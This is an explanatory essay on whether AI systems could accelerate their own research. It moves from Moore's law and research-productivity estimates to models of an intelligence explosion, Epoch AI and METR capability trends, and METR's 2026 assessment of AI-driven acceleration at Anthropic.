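Rising scores also don't imply faster technological progress. Even if the entire Flynn effect had been a real gain in research ability, it might only have kept economic growth steady, because research effort has to keep growing to do that when ideas keep getting harder to find. Jones doubts that research effort could keep growing indefinitely through better researchers rather than more of them. Extra schooling, for example, raises each researcher's productivity by a fixed amount, and the gains stop once schooling levels off, as it largely has in the United States since the 1990s.

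A one-time gain in ability would likewise raise growth for a while and leave technology permanently more advanced than it would otherwise have been. Jones calculates that, with a β of 3, growth that has been pushed from 1% to 2% falls halfway back after 14 years. A burst that short would be easy to miss among wars, recessions and the expansion of research.

Better intelligence tests would remove only part of this uncertainty. One would also need to know how quickly research problems became harder. Measuring this requires decades of data on a technology's progress, in fixed units, and on the number of researchers working on it.

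## Moore's law, and what would follow if computers did the research

Computer chips come close to meeting both requirements. Manufacturers know how many transistors (the tiny switches that carry out calculations) each chip contains, and large manufacturers report what they spend on research. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and that version has held up well. Our World in Data (2024) gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years.

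Fifty years is about two generations, too short for evolution to have noticeably changed the designers' brains. The 25-million-fold increase is therefore a clear case of fast, sustained growth in a technology whose designers stayed much the same.

### How regular was the growth?

Other measures of computing have improved less steadily than the transistor count. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped following its exponential trend in 2004, according to MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Manufacturers then put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. The capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, but only doubled between 2006 and 2010. Hard-disk prices fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011.

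Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) looked at a longer period in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Their six series track the storage, transmission and processing of information, each measured with and without its cost. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century, before electronic computers. In all six, doubling times became shorter, and the departure from exponential growth was statistically significant.

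Nagy and colleagues could not tell which curve growing faster than a single exponential was right. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and two exponentials joined at a break both fitted well, and a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially fitted almost as well. They were wary of the version with a break, because anyone who allows two trends has little reason to rule out a third. The estimated dates for reaching infinity were too uncertain to be useful. The record of world output leaves the same ambiguity about which curve is right, although the data here are much better.

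Time may not be the right variable for Moore's law. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which costs fall as a power of the total amount produced so far. If cost falls as x^(−w), where x is total production, and x grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is also exponential in time. The two laws performed almost equally well on real data. A regular trend over time may therefore reflect growing experience in manufacturing.

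### Eighteen times as many researchers

The blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) described the pace of innovation in computing as independent of the economy, on the grounds that the Great Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term curve. But the economist William Nordhaus, using his own measures of processing speed, found a major break around the Second World War. A curve can also stay smooth because people work harder and harder to maintain it.

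Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much harder they worked.

1. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they took the growth rate to be a constant 35% a year, which corresponds to doubling every two years.
2. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers around the world. For firms that also made other things, they used the firms' patents to estimate how much of the spending went on semiconductors.
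3. They divided this spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired.

This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the spending give declines of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel gives a decline of almost 350-fold, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its own growth exaggerates the trend.

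The American economy as a whole shows the same pattern as chips. Bloom and colleagues estimated that its research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while its research productivity fell 41-fold. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. By one measure, though, research on cotton yields became more productive, and cancer research saved more years of life per publication until the mid-1980s, then fewer.

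The wage adjustment partly accounts for differences in ability. If firms hire less talented people as they expand, they pay those hires less, and each counts as less than one researcher. But the adjustment would miss a rise in ability across the whole educated workforce that raised everyone's pay. If researchers did become more able, the problems must have become more than 18 times as hard.

Whether research is getting harder also depends on the scale used to measure progress, as it did in chess. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that Bloom and colleagues treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. Over 43 years of two-year doublings, transistor density rose about three-million-fold. A researcher in 2014 therefore added about 165,000 times as much density per year as one in 1971, but only one-eighteenth as much percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate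 title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

### Did better chips help to design better chips?

Computers almost certainly helped sustain Moore's law. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, as Naam's account of Intel illustrates. By 2013 the largest processors in one Intel line had more than two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky noted that people could not design at that scale without computers. *Transcending Moore's Law* adds that computers improved manufacturing control.

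The size of the effect is much harder to establish, because research productivity depends on both how hard the problems are and how good the tools are. Bloom and colleagues point out that help from other fields would appear in their data as higher research productivity, and the same must be true of help from better computers. The remaining problems became 18 times as hard if computers made no difference, but 180 times as hard if better computers made each engineer ten times as productive. Transistor counts and research spending would be the same in either case.

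A direct test would give similar teams the same design problem, with tools from different years. A less direct test would compare firms that adopted a new generation of design software at different times. Industry totals allow neither comparison. The smoothness of Moore's law does not help either, because firms often treated the next doubling as a target. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to meet expectations, which would have hidden any variation in how hard each doubling was to achieve.

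### Two years, one year, six months

Throughout this history, better chips made human engineers more productive, but the engineers still thought at the same speed. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff asked in 1985 what would happen if that changed. Ord reconstructs his argument:

1. Researchers working at a constant speed double the speed of computers every two years.
2. AI systems that run on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year.
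3. They then think four times as fast, and the third doubling takes six months.
4. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

Yudkowsky gives a version that starts from 18 months and reaches infinity after three years. He does not believe it as a numerical estimate, but he thinks it contains an important hint that research should go substantially faster once researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking.

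One assumption in the argument is that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but Bloom and colleagues found that the work increased. Another is that better chips make the researchers faster. Since 2004, chips have improved largely by doing more things at once, which makes it easier to run more researchers than to run the same ones faster. Yudkowsky himself emphasises this difference. A fast processor can imitate several slow ones working side by side, but several slow processors cannot always replace a fast one, because some steps have to wait for others. A third assumption is that the research takes no time beyond the thinking, even when it requires something like building a factory.

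### Can anyone project a trend across such a change?

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil about a graph on which Moore's law continued at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest, on the spot, that further progress might become more difficult at the same rate as machines became better at solving problems. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. (He adds that Kurzweil may have changed his view since.)

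His objection applies the Lucas critique, which implies that forecasters should look for something that stays the same when conditions change. If engineers working at a constant speed took two years per doubling, the more fundamental quantity is the amount of engineering a doubling requires rather than the time it takes, and faster engineers should finish that work sooner. The old trend would continue unchanged only if chips became much harder to improve just as AI systems started doing the research, which Yudkowsky considers an unreasonable coincidence.

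Hanson defends projecting from past patterns by arguing that new theories are very easy to invent, and that we can only find out whether a concept is useful by testing it where there is plenty of evidence. He therefore thinks people who forecast something unfamiliar should rely on concepts that have already worked in familiar cases. Anyone can measure transistor counts and economic output, but when Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, nobody had measured the "difficulty" of chip design.

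Hanson predicts from earlier growth eras that the economy will grow much faster, and he thinks copying human-like minds would be enough to cause this. Yudkowsky replied that adding more minds is probably the least valuable use of computing power. He ranked faster and larger minds above it, and better-designed minds highest. He inferred that Hanson must think these other uses were worth little, but Hanson answered that he could leave important factors out of a model without considering them negligible.

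Yudkowsky has the better argument about the direction of the change. A trend produced by researchers of fixed speed is a poor guide to what much faster researchers would do. But his argument gives no estimate of how much faster progress would be, and he concedes that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. Bloom and colleagues have since supplied some of what Hanson asked for, because their method measures difficulty in numbers of researchers.

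### The equation for AI researchers

Recent models replace the assumption of constant difficulty with Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β). In the version Ord describes, A is the computational efficiency of AI, or how much work AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

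dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Doublings speed up if λ is larger than β (which makes the exponent 1+λ−β greater than 1) and slow down if β is larger.

Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β fall on both sides. They assumed that λ is 1 and divided the annual fall in research productivity by the growth rate of the technology. This gives 0.2 for chips (about 7% divided by 35%) and 3.4 for the whole economy (about 5% divided by 1.5%). The table also includes their estimate for publicly traded firms, based on sales. To make the rows comparable, the first doubling takes two years in each.

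| Source of β | β | Exponent 1+λ−β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's assumption | 0 | 2 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.8 | 14 months | 8 months | 4.5 months |
| Sales of firms | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |
| US economy | 3.4 | −1.4 | 11 years | 56 years | 290 years |

The row for chips would reach infinity after 4.7 years, compared with Solomonoff's four. The 18-fold fall in research productivity therefore makes little difference to his argument, even though it looks like strong evidence against an explosion. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers, but chip density rose three-million-fold. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to density, there would have been far more than enough.

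With the economy's β, the same loop slows down. Neither value measures how quickly AI research gets harder, so the table shows how much the outcome depends on β and is not a forecast.

There are also reasons to doubt the result for chips. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a wage, but some of that money bought equipment and materials, which AI labour cannot replace. Their equation also omits the cost of chip factories, which one investor estimated was doubling every three years.

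The Lucas critique also applies to the equation. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year. In the table, research effort doubles in two years and then in months. Bloom and colleagues note that duplicated work could be a much bigger problem if an industry tried to double its research within a year than if it expanded gradually. More duplication would make λ smaller. With β at 0.2, λ would have to fall below 0.2 to stop the acceleration, and nobody knows how far it would fall.

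### More labour or more intelligence?

This is the labour explosion described earlier, in which the same computers do ever more research but no researcher becomes more intelligent. Ord suggests the model may give a lower bound on what would happen, since AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two kinds of research. But he says the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap.

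Even with unlimited labour, AI systems might also remain weak in some areas. Much recent progress in AI came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists, however much computing power is available.

The model holds C constant, but computing power is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the AI chips sold each quarter have 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier. Part of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Much of the rest comes from higher spending. In the equation, an increase in C would speed up AI research even if λ were smaller than β, but this speedup would not show that the loop could sustain itself.

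### How short can a round of research become?

The equation for AI researchers treats improvement as continuous, but each round of the feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the generation times, and each round adds some amount to A, he shows that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of the following hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period
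- the gains add up to infinity.

Solomonoff's argument satisfies both conditions, because its rounds take 2 years, 1 year, ½ year and so on. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if the rounds shrink more slowly. It is finite if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, so that the times shrink as 1/n², but it grows without limit if the nth generation is only n times as fast and the times shrink as 1/n.

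Larger gains per round cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two loops. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n and every round multiplies A by 2^A, yet A never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the second, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and A does reach infinity at a finite date, even though the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. He puts them at decades for replacing the most advanced method of printing chips, months for improving how developers train a model, and seconds for changing the software around a model. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their benefits to run out quickly unless the slower parts also improve.

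A minimum generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows it to be very fast. The table applies different minimums to Solomonoff's example and ignores all other limits.

| Shortest possible doubling | Computing speed after 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (as with human researchers) | 4 times | 32 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 512 times |
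| 6 months | 16 times | 65,536 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 537 million times |
| No minimum | infinite | – |

With a minimum of one year, six months or three months, growth speeds up for a while and then becomes exponential at a faster rate than before. Ord considers it quite plausible that AI would follow this pattern, then level off as improvements run out. He also warns that a constant speed-up could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace.

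### Why returns so far cannot settle the outcome

If the speed of progress depends only on the current level A, so that dA/dt = f(A), then the time to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards. Any finite part of that range adds a finite amount of time, so whether the total is finite depends on how f behaves at levels higher than anyone has measured.

Suppose that f(A) equals A² until A reaches a million, and equals a million times A after that. Someone who measured only the first stretch would find an exponent of 2 and predict that A will reach infinity, but growth later becomes exponential. Now suppose that f(A) is constant until A reaches a million and rises as A² after that. The first stretch looks like steady linear progress, although A will reach infinity.

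Ord still treats the returns as evidence. An exponent above 1 over some range makes an explosion more likely, and an exponent below 1 makes it less likely. But he would also want to know how the exponent has been changing and how far the generation time can fall. Measurements of AI ability are so rough that we could learn very little from an exponent close to 1.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is among the most detailed philosophical criticisms of an intelligence explosion, in which machines quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and that its defenders have not provided evidence to match. It is fair to demand such evidence, but the opposite prediction also needs support. If AI systems could do the research and ran a million times as fast as people, it would be surprising if the next generation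 of chips still took two years.

His most empirical objection is that good ideas become harder to find, and his example is the 18-fold rise in chip research. The rise is real, but growing difficulty stops the loop only if it grows faster than the additional labour can overcome. Bloom and colleagues estimate that this happened in the economy as a whole but not in chips. The economy may be the better comparison if progress in AI requires advances in many fields at once.

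Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in tasks such as chess. This does not show that gains in intelligence would be small, because performance ratings can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. The objection is also weaker against a labour explosion, in which doubling the computing power only needs to double the number of equally able researchers.

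Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. When some parts of a process speed up, the slower parts limit its pace. If a new generation of chips takes 18 months of thinking and six months of manufacturing, infinitely fast thinking would make progress only four times as fast. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent agent would look for ways around an obstacle, perhaps by improving its software, which does not require a new factory. This might remove some bottlenecks, but Ord's reasons for expecting a minimum generation time suggest that others would remain.

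Finally, Thorstad points to physical limits and the cost of resources, and recent reports from the chip industry support him. Hutcheson (2025) argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost of each square centimetre of chip is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it, so shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in chip technology "have slowed to a crawl" despite massive research efforts. A β of 0.2, measured up to 2014, is therefore probably too low for transistor density today. Yet the performance per dollar of AI chips has kept rising substantially, so the slowdown in one component has not stopped progress in the whole system. Finding out how quickly AI research itself gets harder would require measuring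 the progress of AI directly.

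## The faster rise of AI capability scores from 2024

Researchers test AI models much as psychologists test people, by giving each model the same kinds of problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Two measures based on these tests, the ECI and the time horizon, began to rise faster in 2024.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark cannot track AI progress for long, because weak models solve almost none of its tasks and strong models solve almost all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model.

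The method resembles Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C−D))).

If the slope a is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. The units come from setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Like Elo, the ECI is at best an interval scale.

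### Task length as a measure of ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses their ability as a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. For some tasks, experts estimate the time instead.
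2. An AI model with suitable tools attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. One can write it as 1/(1 + (t/h)^a), where t is the length and a is the slope. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

If a is 1 and h is two hours, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

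The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the work as a whole.

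### The break in 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The same kind of analysis found that growth in the time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

An update using data from September 2026 separates reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, from the older kind, which don't. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models of the older kind.

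The individual scores show more than the two averages. The table uses models that set a record for their own group.

| Group | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | 0.3 |
| Non-reasoning | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | GPT-4.5, February 2025 (137.6) | 11 |
| Reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 15 |
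| Reasoning | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 15 |

The 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, more than three times as long as any later model had. Part of the break may therefore be the end of an unusually slow period. However, the flat year is uncertain because the 90% range for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

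Since then the index has stayed close to a straight line. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The trend fitted to earlier models passed 165 in late August 2026 and 167 in mid-October. It reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

The time horizon is harder to update. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend.

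| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new figure for 2019 relies on the old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, as one would expect if growth had sped up. But the choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the same models, the new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

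The time horizon is least reliable for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

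### Eight curves and four measures

A line with a break in it will nearly always fit past data better than a line without one, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well eight curves predicted later data. In the table, y is the score and t is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
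| Broken line | a single break, if the data justify one |
| Line with a logarithmic bend | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The study applied these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line for the logarithm of the time horizon means that the time horizon itself grew exponentially.

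For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured its error on the next six months of scores. They then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. They also checked whether leaving out any single model changed which curve performed best, and tried four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or using all main releases from three large companies.

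A single straight line poorly predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split did best across the three. It implied a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. But on each measure alone, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The researchers also already knew that reasoning models had done well when they chose the split, which gave it an advantage.

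The choice of curve matters little for describing 2024 but a lot for forecasting. Two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its new, faster pace, while a hyperbola implies that it will keep speeding up. In an earlier comparison using models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizon much better than a hyperbola. The ECI scores published since the April study also fit the straight line better, although a gentle upward curve would be hard to distinguish from it over so short a time.

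A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because laboratories have not trained models for the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. But the WeirdML data cover only about one year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

### Could both measures share a fault?

The ECI and the time horizon may both have started rising faster because newer, harder tests separate models more sharply than older ones. Their agreement would be good evidence that AI progress really sped up if the two measures were independent.

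Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them gives those skills more weight in the ECI's measure of general capability. Scores on the newer benchmarks also rise with capability about one and a half times as steeply, on average, as scores on the older ones. The ECI formula allows for different slopes, but this correction works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. If some do not, steady progress can look like acceleration when models move from one set of benchmarks to the next.

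The time horizon has a similar join, because METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. A long task often requires getting many steps right in a row. If a model's reliability on a single step improves from 99% to 99.5%, its score on one-step tasks hardly changes, but its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 61%. One curve fitted to both sets cannot have the right slope for each. The share of tasks that models complete began to rise faster roughly when they had mastered most of the short ones.

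Changing the scale would not remove a sharp break in the trend unless the scale itself bends sharply at the same place, as it may here. WeirdML shows no break, but it is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope, so this result is as consistent with a measurement fault as with Epoch AI's explanation. The mathematics index doesn't clearly distinguish the two either, because it too combines an older, easier benchmark with newer ones.

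The best reply is that models have also achieved results outside benchmarks, which no choice of benchmarks could produce. Epoch AI reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find them by itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so that a computer can check every step.

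These achievements show that ability has grown a great deal, but not when the growth sped up. If models could not solve any open problems in 2023 but can solve several in 2026, they may have improved steadily until they were good enough. Finding a speed-up in 2024 would require counting comparable achievements from before and after that year, and early models had almost none to count.

Tests on ordinary work are also too recent to show a trend. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee, although two of them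 had the highest scores on the ECI.

The cleanest check would be to run models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of realistic tasks. Chess testers can do this with old programs, but companies withdraw old AI models, which is one reason METR estimated new time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. On the present evidence, progress in mathematics and programming probably sped up in 2024. A near doubling in the growth rate of general ability is much less certain, because the size of the increase depends on how the tests are combined.

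### What changed in 2024?

Within a few months, laboratories made several changes, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the areas where Epoch AI found acceleration. The evidence is thinner in other areas. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to tasks such as self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth at very different levels of ability, but this does not establish that growth sped up in those areas.

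Models also began to use more computation for each answer. Part of the gain in scores may come from this, just as a person usually does better on a problem when given an hour instead of a minute. Extra computation could explain the one-off jump more easily than the steeper trend that followed, unless models kept using more of it each year. Its effect is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, which also taught models to use the extra computation well. One could separate them by comparing models from before and after the break with the same amount of computation per answer.

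More spending on chips and staff surely helped too, but steady growth in spending cannot by itself explain why scores began to rise faster. Spending would have had to speed up at the same time or shift to a use with higher returns, and reinforcement learning may have been such a use. If so, the faster pace could be temporary. Laboratories started with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it tenfold at modest cost, but each further tenfold increase costs far more. On this account, the rise should slow at some point, though GPT-6 Astra's score showed no sign of a slowdown by the autumn of 2026.

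Finally, scores can rise because training resembles the test. Hong and colleagues compare some AI models to a high school student who is taught to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The gains are also uneven. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Uneven gains were a warning sign in the twentieth-century rise of IQ scores too, where particular skills improved more than general ability.

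Reasoning models alone do not explain the timing very well. The estimated break in the ECI came five months before the first reasoning model, and non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the year from February 2024. But with so few record-setting models, the break could easily have come some months earlier or later. Heavier reinforcement learning may also have improved models not classed as reasoning models, and Epoch AI warns that the division between the two groups is not clean.

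### Why this was not an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to design better AI systems. The dates make it unlikely that this caused the break. The table gives METR's time horizons for models released before and after the break.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
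| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |

In the spring of 2024, the best public models could complete only about half of the programming tasks that take a person a few minutes. They may have saved researchers some typing, and laboratories could use them to write or grade training examples, but they seem unlikely to have nearly doubled the pace of progress. Models that could take over hours of a programmer's work arrived more than a year later. Laboratories have stronger models before the public does, but a lead of a few months would not account for a gap of more than a year.

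People caused the faster rise by using new training methods and more computing power. Better technology sped up the growth of machine intelligence, which is the reverse of the usual proposal for human history, that more intelligent minds sped up technology. In 2024, the more intelligent machines themselves sped up technology only weakly, if at all.

Since the faster rise began in 2024, ECI scores have increased by about 15 points a year, both before and after GPT-5. If each generation of models had made AI research noticeably faster, and nothing else had changed, the yearly increase should have grown. So far, the rate seems to have risen once and then stayed about the same.

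But AI could have contributed to the later gains even if scores rose in a straight line. Each further point may have become harder to gain, and growing help from AI could have kept the pace constant, just as growing numbers of researchers sustained Moore's law. Testing this would require knowing how much of the research AI did and how much it sped up the rest, and only the laboratories have those records.

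## Anthropic in 2025 and 2026: dividing a speed-up among its causes

By April 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models. Anthropic nevertheless attributed this jump to human research. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic put the effect of AI help "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's pace and said the speed-up was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, noted that Anthropic has not published the method it used to estimate AI's effect.

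Size may also explain part of the jump, because Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Anthropic's earlier ones. A step up in size can raise scores once without changing how fast they rise afterwards. If that happened here, later models would have gone back to improving at the old pace.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to estimate how much of an acceleration AI itself caused. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw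 Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic provided its models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

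METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have ended the disagreement.

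### How much faster did scores rise?

METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated each unreleased model to when most employees could first use it. The newer trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
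| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. As in the chess example, the size of a change in pace depends on how the index spaces its points.

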